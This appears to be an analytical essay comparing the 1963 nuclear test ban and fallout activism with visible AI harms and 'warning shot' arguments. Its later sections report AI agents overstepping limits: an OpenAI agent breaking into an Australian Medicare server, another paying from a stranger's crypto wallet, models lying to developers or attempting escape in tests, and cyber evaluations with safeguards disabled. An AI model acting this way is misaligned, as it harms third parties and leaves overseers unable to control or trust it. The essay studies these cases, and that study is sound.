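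Strontium-90 in St. Louis baby teeth fell by half within about four years of the treaty, History News Network reports. Only about 9% of strontium-90 decays in four years, so most of the drop came because fresh fallout stopped landing on pasture. Levels did not fall further because the soil still held strontium-90 from earlier tests.

This decline would have begun without the treaty, because both superpowers had finished their atmospheric test series by the end of 1962. The treaty prevented another round of tests like those of 1961 and 1962, which had pushed contamination to a new peak after it declined during the moratorium.

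The two countries carried out more nuclear explosions in the ten years from 1963 than in the ten years before.

| Explosions | 1953–1962 | 1963–1972 |
|---|---|---|
| American weapon tests | 268 | 385 |
| American peaceful explosions | 3 | 23 |
| Soviet explosions of all kinds | 218 | 157 |

The treaty moved American tests underground but did not change how often they took place. The United States averaged about 38 weapon tests a year in the seven or so years of the first decade when it was testing, and 38 or 39 a year after 1962. Its testing seems to have accelerated only if the first decade's average includes the moratorium of almost three years. The Soviet average fell by about half, from 31 explosions a year to 16, because the Soviet Union never matched the American pace underground.

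Some underground tests leaked. In January 1965 a 140-kiloton Soviet explosion at Chagan, in Kazakhstan, released about a fifth of its debris into the air, and some of it fell on Japan. In December 1970 a 10-kiloton American test called Baneberry split the ground in Nevada and sent radioactive gas up to 10,000 feet. These leaks were small compared with the fallout of 1961 and 1962.

The treaty did little to restrict weapon designers. Burr and Montford conclude that it helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *The Partial Test Ban Treaty* that an early ban on all tests could have prevented some of the most dangerous weapons of the Cold War, including warheads small enough for one missile to carry several.

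### France and China

France announced on July 29, 1963, that it would not join the treaty, and China refused two days later. Kennedy had hinted to Charles de Gaulle, the French president, that American help might make French atmospheric tests unnecessary. De Gaulle answered that any conditions on the use of French weapons would be "incompatible with sovereignty". France later exploded about 50 bombs over the South Pacific, the last in 1974.

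China exploded its first bomb on October 16, 1964, 14 months after the treaty was signed. Burr and Montford count 22 more Chinese atmospheric tests, the last in 1980. The French and Chinese tests after the treaty make up about 13% of all the atmospheric tests UNSCEAR counted.

Before the signing, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, asked his government's nuclear experts what the treaty would mean. They told him that the three powers had already tested enough in the atmosphere to lose little by stopping, and could keep expanding their arsenals with underground tests. Beijing called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". Chinese officials nevertheless felt international pressure to test underground, and China first did so in 1969.

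The treaty's effect on other countries is harder to judge. In March 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and nine do today. Underground tests cost more than atmospheric ones, which may have discouraged some governments. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and American pressure on allies also discouraged them, so the 1963 treaty deserves at most part of the credit.

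### The movement declines

Public pressure to end testing weakened once fallout was no longer a major worry, according to *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a nuclear weapons-free world* (Peace and Health Blog, 2023) by Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the disarmament movement. *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* (Peace Magazine) adds that activists were exhausted after ten years of campaigning, that many thought the treaty and better relations with Moscow had ended the danger, and that others turned to opposing the Vietnam War. In St. Louis, the Committee for Nuclear Information stopped collecting teeth and soon dissolved.

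Some opposition to underground tests continued. Greenpeace began in 1971 as a protest against a test on the Alaskan island of Amchitka. But underground tests did not contaminate the milk of families thousands of kilometers away, so campaigners had lost their best way of reaching people who did not follow arms control.

The United States stopped testing only in 1992. *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban* (Cortright, 2025) gives most of the credit to a campaign that began in 1985, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests. In three months, American groups collected more than a million signatures calling for the United States to do the same. In 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for tests above one kiloton, but the Senate did not agree. In 1992 both houses passed a nine-month moratorium and a ban on all tests after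 1996. Supporters attached these measures to a spending bill that included money for Texas, the home state of President George H. W. Bush, who reluctantly signed the bill.

Cortright can therefore identify a specific way that protest worked. Activists persuaded members of Congress, which controlled the money. But the Senate did not agree until the year after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the military case for testing was much weaker. Governments signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it is still not in force because several countries, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification.

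### Pressure on Eisenhower

The best evidence that public feeling changed government policy comes from the Eisenhower years, because officials discussed it frankly in private. In May 1954, two months after the Bravo test, Eisenhower told his National Security Council that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". He thought a moratorium might put the Soviet Union in an awkward position. According to the Peace and Health Blog essay, he later told leading weapons scientists that the country could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms".

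His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, made the fullest argument, at a meeting with outside advisers on April 26, 1958. He sent the president a record of the meeting in *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower*. Dulles told the advisers that the United States might lose Japan, Germany and Britain over the next few years if it did not soon show that it favored reducing arms. He asked whether better nuclear weapons were worth the "moral isolation of the United States".

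Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission called testing "a false issue", saying the danger to humanity came from nuclear war. He also doubted that a halt would win much goodwill, since the goodwill from earlier American gestures had not lasted. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, said the military opposed a halt unless it came with important gains in other areas of arms control. But James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, reported that the United States would be ahead in warheads at the end of its current test series. His committee questioned whether five more years of tests were worth the small improvements they would bring.

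Dulles worried about opinion in other countries, not about American voters. This fits the polls, in which most Americans opposed a one-sided halt to testing. Japanese petitioners and British marchers may therefore have influenced American policy more than American protesters did, because Japan and Britain were allies that Washington needed to keep.

Dulles also worried about foreign opinion because the Soviet Union was competing for it. Without that competition, the United States could have waited for the criticism to pass. Shortly before Moscow announced a halt to its nuclear tests in March 1958, Dulles suggested that Eisenhower promise a two-year pause after the coming American tests. American intelligence expected the Soviet announcement within two or three days, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*.

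Eisenhower made a concession to the military in return. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* records that in July he told Dulles a political decision was probably coming soon, so he was inclined to let the Atomic Energy Commission add any tests it really needed to the current series. In August he offered to stop testing for a year. When Strauss objected, Eisenhower replied that the Commission's policy "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future".

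Public pressure and the advice of Killian's scientists thus both favored stopping tests, although the military disagreed. Dulles could argue that testing was too politically damaging partly because the scientists had found that stopping would do little military harm. If they had reported that the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States, Eisenhower might well have accepted the isolation and kept testing.

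The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf reaches a similar conclusion in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), arguing that protest can make a government more willing to seek an arms agreement. Activists may worry politicians who face an election, find allies in Congress, or strengthen officials who already favor talks. That fairly well describes the United States in 1958, when Killian and Dulles were arguing against Strauss. But a government's willingness to talk does not ensure an agreement, and the talks that began that October produced none for almost five years.

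### Kennedy, Cousins and the broadcast

Wittner's account of the Kennedy years in *Looking Back* concentrates on Norman Cousins, the magazine editor who helped found SANE. Cousins saw Kennedy in November 1962 and offered to take a message to Khrushchev. After the talks on inspections failed, Kennedy met him for 80 minutes on March 12, 1963, and asked him to go back. Cousins talked with Khrushchev for six hours that April. Khrushchev finally accepted that the quarrel had been "an honest misunderstanding", but said the next move was up to Kennedy.

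Cousins then urged Kennedy to give "the most important single speech" of his presidency, and wrote a draft that Kennedy's speechwriter used for the address at American University. Wittner quotes the White House aide Arthur Schlesinger, who believed the State Department would never have proposed such a speech. After the treaty was signed, Cousins planned the public campaign for Senate approval and debated Edward Teller on television. Kennedy gave Cousins one of the original signed copies.

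This makes a good case that a leader of the movement helped restart the negotiations, but it is less clear that the movement itself did. Cousins edited a national magazine and had easy access to politicians, so he might have served as a messenger without SANE. Wittner replies that Cousins's position in the movement increased his influence, which is plausible but hard to test. Cousins's involvement also does not explain the form of the treaty, because Kennedy was still seeking a comprehensive ban when he sent Cousins to Moscow.

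Two of Kennedy's officials thought public feeling mattered a great deal. Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, later said public campaigning was a main reason Kennedy pushed for a ban. Arthur Dean, who negotiated in Geneva, believed that opposition to atmospheric tests would force the United States to stop them within four years even without a treaty. If Kennedy agreed, he had good reason to want a treaty, since it would also stop Soviet atmospheric tests, while the United States would give up only tests it would soon have to stop anyway.

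However, Kennedy resumed atmospheric testing in April 1962, when the movement was near its height. He disliked the decision, and Macmillan, the State Department and Wiesner had opposed new tests. But he put his need to look strong ahead of the protesters' demands. In March he had explained that if the United States failed to respond to the Soviet series, Moscow would attribute this to "our fear of world opinion". The protests did affect how he tested, as he allowed atmospheric tests only if they were necessary, could not be done underground, and kept fallout low.

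Kennedy announced the treaty in a televised address on July 26, 1963. He gave four reasons: better relations with the Soviet Union, less fallout, fewer countries with nuclear weapons, and a slower arms race on terms that favored American security. On fallout, he spoke of children and grandchildren "with cancer in their bones, with leukemia in their blood". He accepted that their number might seem small compared with natural hazards, but said that even one death or one malformed baby should concern everyone. Pauling and Sakharov had made a similar argument in 1958.

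The address is strong evidence that Kennedy expected worry about fallout to help win support for the treaty. It is weaker evidence of why he wanted one, because he was speaking to voters two months before a Senate vote he feared losing. His private unease about mushroom clouds and milk in April 1962 is better evidence that his concern was sincere, since he expressed it in a meeting where almost nobody shared it.

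### How fallout became the problem to solve

In *Political Fallout* (2020), the historian Toshihiro Higuchi treats fallout as one of the first global environmental crises and examines why governments could not settle the dispute over it by publishing more science. Scientists could measure how much strontium-90 was in milk, but whether the risk was acceptable depended on political and moral judgments. The people who drank the milk had not agreed to the risk, and many of them lived in countries with no nuclear weapons. As the argument went on, governments found it harder to treat a small risk as no risk.

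American officials ran into this difficulty at the April 1958 meeting that Dulles reported to Eisenhower. General Alfred Gruenther, one of the advisers, suggested commissioning an authoritative study to prove that fallout from tests was harmless. Strauss and Killian told him that the American National Academy of Sciences and the British Medical Research Council had already studied the question. Another participant called a coming United Nations report "overwhelmingly reassuring", but predicted that one or two sentences on genetic damage would get all the headlines.

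Higuchi's approach helps explain why the treaty allowed underground tests. Campaigners objected that testing drove the arms race, made war more likely, and contaminated food. Once the public argument was mostly about contamination, a government could answer it by moving the tests underground. The focus on fallout brought the movement many supporters, but it also gave the nuclear powers an easy way to satisfy them.

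### Strategic reasons for a treaty

Many U.S. government records from 1961 to 1963 are about China. Kennedy and his advisers believed that a nuclear-armed China would threaten the United States and weaken its influence in Asia. Burr and Montford report that they considered joint military action with the Soviet Union if China ignored a treaty. Kennedy told Harriman, his negotiator, to sound out Khrushchev on the subject in Moscow, but Khrushchev was not interested and argued that China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb.

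American officials did not expect a test ban to stop China by itself. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded in February 1963 that a ban would not greatly hinder new nuclear powers, though it would make other measures more likely to succeed. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, wrote that month that China was unlikely to sign. A partial ban would do even less to stop new nuclear powers, because a country could develop its first bomb with underground tests. Some of Kennedy's advisers knew this but "believed it was worth a try".

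China probably mattered more to the Soviet decision. In 1958 China was still an ally that Khrushchev had reason not to offend. Moscow ended its military-technology agreement with China in June 1959, and by July 1963 Chinese and Soviet officials were quarreling in Moscow while Harriman negotiated the treaty there. The wife of Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, told the American ambassador that the treaty would let the world "call [Beijing] to account" when it tested a nuclear weapon.

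Public feeling mattered to this plan. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted to show China as "the only nation refusing to cooperate on this highly emotional subject". A treaty could embarrass China only if people around the world already objected to atmospheric tests, so the protests had given Khrushchev something he could use against a rival.

The Cuban Missile Crisis explains the treaty's timing better than protest does. It frightened both leaders, and Khrushchev later recalled seeing the test ban talks as a good way to reduce tension afterwards. But the crisis does not explain why they agreed on a partial ban. For months after it, they kept negotiating about inspections for a comprehensive ban, and Burr and Montford note that Khrushchev rejected a limited treaty outright until late spring.

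*The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty* (Mastny, 2008) asks whether the two sides missed an opportunity for détente, a lasting reduction in Cold War tension. *An Abstract of Vojtech Masny's "The 1963 Nuclear Test Ban Treaty"*, a student's summary of the article, says Mastny concludes that they did, because Khrushchev gained what he wanted from a limited treaty and the United States did not press him to go further. If Khrushchev mainly wanted better relations with the West, this would explain why he accepted terms that his own weapons officials disliked and why he kept asking for a non-aggression pact.

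### Whether the ban was cheap

The simplest strategic explanation is that the powers gave up only what mattered little to them. There is good evidence that this was true of the United States. In October 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission was already planning to continue underground tests "to improve our techniques", in case atmospheric tests were banned. In July 1962 McNamara advised Kennedy that even a comprehensive ban would probably favor the United States, because it was ahead in smaller, more efficient weapons. An atmospheric ban would let the country keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. When the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff questioned the value of such a ban at a meeting on July 9, 1963, Kennedy told him that it was "to the advantage of the U.S."

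The evidence points the other way for the Soviet Union, which had almost no experience of underground testing. Khrushchev would have preferred a comprehensive ban, partly because it would have ended spending on tests. The Soviet test rate halved after 1963, which suggests that his weapons officials were right to expect a disadvantage. That disadvantage was not small, though he might have judged it acceptable after two large test series.

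Both governments gave up little by signing the treaty, but that also cannot explain why either wanted to stop atmospheric tests. These tests were cheaper than underground ones and still useful to the military, so a government would give them up only in return for something, such as less criticism abroad, better relations with a rival or pressure on China.

The following table compares the main explanations with the three facts that any account of the treaty has to explain.

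| Explanation | Why 1963, not 1959? | Why a partial ban? | Why did Khrushchev accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest over fallout | Poor fit: pressure was already strong in 1958 | Good fit: the ban removed most fallout | Some fit: he cared about opinion abroad |
| Hindering or isolating China | Good fit: the alliance between Moscow and Beijing had broken down | Poor fit: China could still test underground | Good fit |
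| Cuban Missile Crisis | Good fit | No prediction | Good fit, though he took eight months |
| Low military cost | Poor fit: the United States offered an atmospheric ban in 1959 | Good fit for the United States | Poor fit: the Soviet Union was far behind underground |

Atmospheric tests caused most of the fallout, were the easiest to detect, and were the ones the United States could most easily do without. We would therefore expect the treaty to take the same partial form whether its main cause was protest, verification or military interest, so that form is weak evidence for any of them.

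World opinion does explain one detail, Khrushchev's refusal to allow an exception for peaceful explosions. Neither military interest nor China gave him a strong reason to refuse it. Burr and Montford also report that he accepted a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water because he believed it met the demands of world opinion. But their summary of a July 30, 1963 CIA briefing on Soviet motives does not mention public protest. It lists the spread of nuclear weapons, China, and better relations in Europe that would allow cuts in military spending.

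### Whether the baby teeth persuaded Kennedy

Popular accounts often say that the St. Louis survey contributed directly to the treaty. The UNC Gillings School's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity to understand* (2021) says that Kennedy and the Senate received the findings, "leading to the signing" of the treaty. It also describes a phone call in the spring of 1962 to the home of Louise Reiss, who had directed the survey. Her young son, Eric, answered, and the caller said he was John Kennedy and asked to speak to her.

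The call may well have happened. A son would likely remember a president asking for his mother, and Kennedy was thinking about fallout that spring. But the story depends on the son's memory and doesn't include what Kennedy and Reiss discussed. If the date is right, the call did not stop Kennedy from resuming atmospheric tests. He announced his plans on March 2 and gave final approval on April 18, and the tests began a week later.

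The order of events is a greater problem for the claim. Kennedy and Macmillan first offered the Soviet Union a ban on atmospheric tests on September 3, 1961. Reiss did not publish the survey's first results until November 24. Eisenhower had made a similar offer in 1959, when the survey had only begun to collect teeth. The results could have strengthened Kennedy's interest in a partial ban, but they cannot have given him the idea.

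Information about the survey did reach the White House by another route. History News Network reports that Wiesner received it when Kennedy was "already seeking a test ban treaty." Wiesner could have passed it on to Kennedy, who was uneasy about fallout in milk and would probably have been interested. Yet in Burr and Montford's accounts of the meetings about a ban, Kennedy's advisers argue about inspections, Soviet cheating, China, the Senate and foreign opinion, not about teeth. The collection is mainly about negotiations, so this is only modest evidence that the survey had little influence.

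Louise Reiss's husband, Eric, also a physician, testified before the Senate when it was considering the treaty. The Foreign Relations Committee held its hearings from August 8 to 27, 1963, after the three foreign ministers had signed the text, so his testimony could have influenced only the vote to approve it. The Senate approved the treaty with 14 votes to spare, and support from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Republican leaders probably persuaded more senators than the study of baby teeth did.

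The St. Louis tooth survey most likely influenced the treaty indirectly, by helping to make the public familiar with fallout's danger to children. Kennedy appealed to that fear when he presented the treaty to the public. But milk readings, the Lucky Dragon, Pauling's petition and the women's protests had the same effect, and most of them began before anyone had analyzed a tooth from the survey.

### Which claims survive

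One way to sort the remaining claims is to ask what would probably have happened without each cause.

There would almost certainly have been no treaty in 1963 if Khrushchev had not changed his policy, since he had turned down a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962. American and British protesters could influence him only indirectly, by making atmospheric tests unpopular in countries whose opinion he valued.

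The treaty would probably have failed in Washington if it had also banned underground tests. The Joint Chiefs made continued testing a condition of their support, and Kennedy did not think he could be sure of Senate approval without them.

An agreement limited to atmospheric tests seems unlikely without the protests, though this is harder to establish. Kennedy and Khrushchev would still have wanted to avoid another crisis like Cuba, and Kennedy would still have worried about China. But a comprehensive ban would have addressed the worry about China better, and the two leaders could have tried to avoid another crisis through other agreements, such as the one they made that June to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. Public anger about fallout gave them a reason to stop atmospheric tests in particular. It was also much of Eisenhower's reason for the moratorium and talks of 1958,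 and the private records of his reasons are clearer than any from 1963.

Without the tooth survey, the three governments would almost certainly have signed the same treaty.

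## Whether any AI harm is as visible and attributable as fallout

Fallout gave governments a reason to stop atmospheric tests in particular, and an AI harm would have to do something similar for limits on AI. Fallout had six properties that helped:

- **Outsiders could measure it.** Chemists in St. Louis and Helsinki could check official figures without help from the governments that exploded the bombs.
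- **It reached ordinary families.** Strontium-90 was in milk, which people bought every day.
- **Its source was certain.** Strontium-90 in a tooth proved exposure to fallout, though not that fallout had made the child ill.
- **It grew with the activity.** Levels in teeth rose as countries tested more.
- **Stopping the activity stopped it.** Levels dropped during the moratorium and again after the treaty, although the soil kept some strontium-90 for decades.
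- **It affected citizens of both rivals.** Russian and American children absorbed fallout from each other's tests.

These properties come from a single case, so we cannot tell which of them a successful campaign needs. Protests began after fallout sickened the Lucky Dragon's crew, before strontium-90 in milk was a public issue. Harm to both rivals also matters most when it crosses borders. American families could not get clean milk while the Soviet Union kept testing, so their government needed an agreement. If China and the United States are each harmed by their own AI companies, each can pass its own law without an agreement.

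The table applies the six properties to fallout and to five AI cases. The ratings are judgments, and the reasons follow.

| Case | Outsiders can measure it | Reaches ordinary families | Source is certain | Grows with the activity | Stops with the activity | Crosses between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout | yes | yes | yes | yes | mostly, over years | yes |
| Deaths linked to chatbots | single cases, not the total | yes | product known, cause of death disputed | probably | probably | rarely |
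| Medicare portal breach | only after OpenAI reported it | no | yes | unclear | yes | no |
| Outages of November 2026 | yes, but not their cause | yes | no | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Data centers | yes | mainly near the sites | yes | yes | mostly | only through prices |
| Cyber test results | yes, with access to the model | no | yes | yes | no, finished models keep the skill | potentially |

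### Deaths linked to chatbots

Deaths attributed to chatbots are the closest AI parallel to the fishermen sickened by fallout in 1954, because the victims are identifiable. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faces dozens of private lawsuits. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, filed three more, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In another case, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

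When a chatbot is blamed for a death, the main evidence is often the saved conversation, which can show what the chatbot told the person and when. No family in St. Louis had comparable evidence. But the conversation cannot prove that the person would otherwise have lived, and companies can point to other causes.

Counting suicides caused by chatbots is harder still. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. At the worldwide suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year, more than 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. A thousand more deaths would raise that total by less than 1%, which outsiders could not detect from death statistics, much as doctors could not tell which cancers fallout had caused.

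OpenAI can measure more than anyone else because it holds the conversations. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million of the roughly 800 million at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This is an estimate of how many people in distress were using ChatGPT, and it doesn't measure how many ChatGPT harmed or helped.

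According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's review of court records, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by October 25, 2026. Moen counts only one substantive ruling, from May 2025. A mother had sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. The judge let most of her claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI later settled, so no jury decided whether its product had caused the death. The company has also filed for bankruptcy.

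Chatbot companies may still have weaker legal defenses than social media companies had. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have refused to give chatbots the protection of Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) describes how families have now asked a San Francisco court to decide whether OpenAI is responsible.

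American states have joined in, with Florida suing OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states following on October 14. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarizes their argument that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. The states are following a strategy that won $942 million from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. But 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, and seven of the eight who sued OpenAI on October 14 are Republicans.

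The eight complaints should not count as eight independent findings, because the states have the same lawyers and the complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants rules for the whole industry. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with parental controls.

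Legislators have taken a similar approach. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, the companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that the chatbot is a machine. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules for humanlike chatbots that would require a person to take over if a user spoke of suicide. Both countries evidently see a danger, but each can deal with it without the other's cooperation. None of these measures limits how capable a model may become.

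### The Medicare portal breach

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, but failed. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server through the public reporting page, without an account or password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

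The source is about as certain as it could be, because the developer admitted responsibility. But no outsider had noticed anything:

- **By August 12**, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- **On September 10**, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed a government inbox meant for tips from the public.
- **On September 11**, staff read the email.
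- **On September 15**, they confirmed that the weakness was real.

The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. If OpenAI had not searched its own records, Australia might never have found out.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page by October 16. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, an agent made a payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet on June 26 after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned", and OpenAI didn't discover this until September.

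Independent researchers depend on the same companies for evidence, whereas people outside the Atomic Energy Commission had their own radiation counters to measure fallout. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of such behavior, includes 24 incidents from public documents. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that investigates thoroughly and publishes its findings will therefore appear more dangerous than one that does neither. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI has acknowledged that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting this kind of misbehavior.

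The Australian government reacted strongly. According to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations, and officials looked into whether three other government systems had been compromised. In November, Albanese announced plans for a regulator to enforce safety standards on every frontier AI company operating in Australia. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) adds that the companies would have to report "misaligned behavior", meaning actions that conflict with their developers' intentions, and that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

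The Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review by its own agencies. One is to create a crime of "failure to prevent", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A company could be guilty of it if a model it developed caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm.

OpenAI also stopped models from using the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its automated grading and extended its monitoring. Cutting off live internet access resembles moving bomb tests underground, because it protects other people's computers while the company continues to develop the same models.

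### The outages of November 2026

People could notice the outages that began on November 11, 2026, without instruments. Within a week, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI, but the government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures, the Associated Press (November 2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

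AI may have contributed indirectly to the outage at the National Security Agency. AI models have become good at finding flaws in software, so organizations are hurrying to repair those flaws before attackers can use them, and a hasty repair can break a system. The US director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for the outage. Even if that is right, a campaigner would have to explain that an AI model found a flaw, that the flaw led to a rushed repair, and that the repair caused the failure. The company whose model found the flaw could fairly say that finding it was a service.

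Airlines could count exactly how many passengers the outages delayed, but that count did not reveal what caused the outages. They also left no trace comparable to the strontium-90 in fallout that would identify the cause.

### The local burdens of data centers

A data center, a building full of computers that train and run AI models, has an address and an owner. Its neighbors can watch the construction and hear the cooling fans, and the utility can measure how much power and water it uses. Data centers match or nearly match fallout on most of the six properties.

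The cost of data centers can also be traced to people who live farther away. PJM, the largest American electricity market, holds auctions in which power plants are paid to be available. In 2025, its independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, recalculated the result of one auction without existing and planned data centers. It estimated that they accounted for $9.3 billion of the year's $14.7 billion cost. Households pay such costs through their electricity bills. Not all data centers run AI, so AI's share is less certain.

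The burden of data centers mostly stays within one country. A Chinese company's data center in Inner Mongolia does not raise power bills in Virginia. Electronics prices are an exception. In December 2026 Android Authority reported a forecast by the market researcher IDC that the average smartphone would cost about 29% more in 2026, because AI orders had made memory chips scarce. Buyers in both countries pay the higher price, whichever country's companies order the chips. But few parents will fear a more expensive phone as parents once feared milk contaminated by fallout.

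Authorities can deal with each of these burdens separately by refusing a permit, making the company pay for its own power plant or sending the project to another county. In Australia, the Medicare breach led to more scrutiny of data center approvals, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), although the agent had nothing to do with any Australian data center. Anger about one effect of AI can therefore spread to another.

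### Test results

Strontium readings worried people before anyone could show that fallout had made them ill. The closest equivalent in AI is a test of what a model could do if someone misused it or it acted on its own. Such tests can measure the hazard before anyone is harmed.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs simulated company networks and asks models to break into them. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest network, unaided, in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

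The conditions favored the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than intended. But the institute had also hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in. The test is good evidence that the models can do this work, but weaker evidence that a real attack on a well-guarded company would succeed.

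Strontium readings were better suited to alarming the public than AI test results are. They measured something already in children's bodies, whereas a cyber test is more like a measure of a bomb's explosive force, which shows only the potential for harm. The strontium unit also let anyone compare 1955 with 1963, while AI tests go out of date as models master them, and their results depend on the setup. An expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* said of one rogue agent that no single benchmark score could capture its behavior, because a system may act very differently with other tools, access or safeguards.

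Chemists could test for fallout in milk bought from a shop, but outside evaluators need access to an AI model, and before its release that requires the developer's cooperation.

Governments have responded to the hazard mostly by advising potential victims. Defence Connect's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn* reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told organizations to install security patches faster, replace old systems, restrict access and rehearse for an attack. An advisory under Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework warns of a "vulnerability storm" and calls the security basics the most effective defense. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* reports that the Home Affairs department also issued a mandatory direction to government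 bodies after the Medicare breach.

This is closer to telling families to use powdered milk than to banning tests, though software repairs give much better protection.

### Whether a warning shot would lead to wider limits

Many people who hope for a warning shot worry less about chatbots and data portals than about superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in almost every respect. They hope a smaller disaster would persuade governments to limit such systems before anyone builds one. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) doubt that it would in *Will there be warning shots?*, an essay that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to frontier AI.

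They argue that a superintelligence able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that people survive will come from a weaker system, and people could easily draw a different lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the danger was the wrong people having AI, and that the companies must hurry to build a better defense against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, the companies could say that a smarter model would have detected the trick.

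People may also get used to bad behavior by AI. According to the essay, some people around 2010 expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and people usually responded that the tests were artificial or the behavior was rare. A slightly more determined attempt next year will not get much attention.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with COVID. Some biologists had warned for years about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. COVID then killed millions, and researchers still disagree about whether it began in a laboratory. They argue that even a small chance of a laboratory origin should have been enough to stop the riskiest experiments, but these largely continued.

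COVID is a fair warning about how governments behave under uncertainty. Its most important difference from fallout here is that nobody could prove where the virus came from, whereas everybody knew that strontium-90 came from nuclear tests. If an AI developer's own logs contained proof that its model had caused a disaster, the company would find it harder to divert attention from its role. An AI-assisted pandemic would probably be more like COVID, since a virus contains no record of who or what helped design it.

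They also argue that a warning shot might frighten a company without teaching it how to make the next model safe. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to work out what had gone wrong and fix it. AI developers cannot trace a model's misbehavior to a faulty part in the same way, so they retrain the model until the behavior becomes rare. This difference is an argument for stopping, but it also means a company that retrained its model could honestly report that it had responded.

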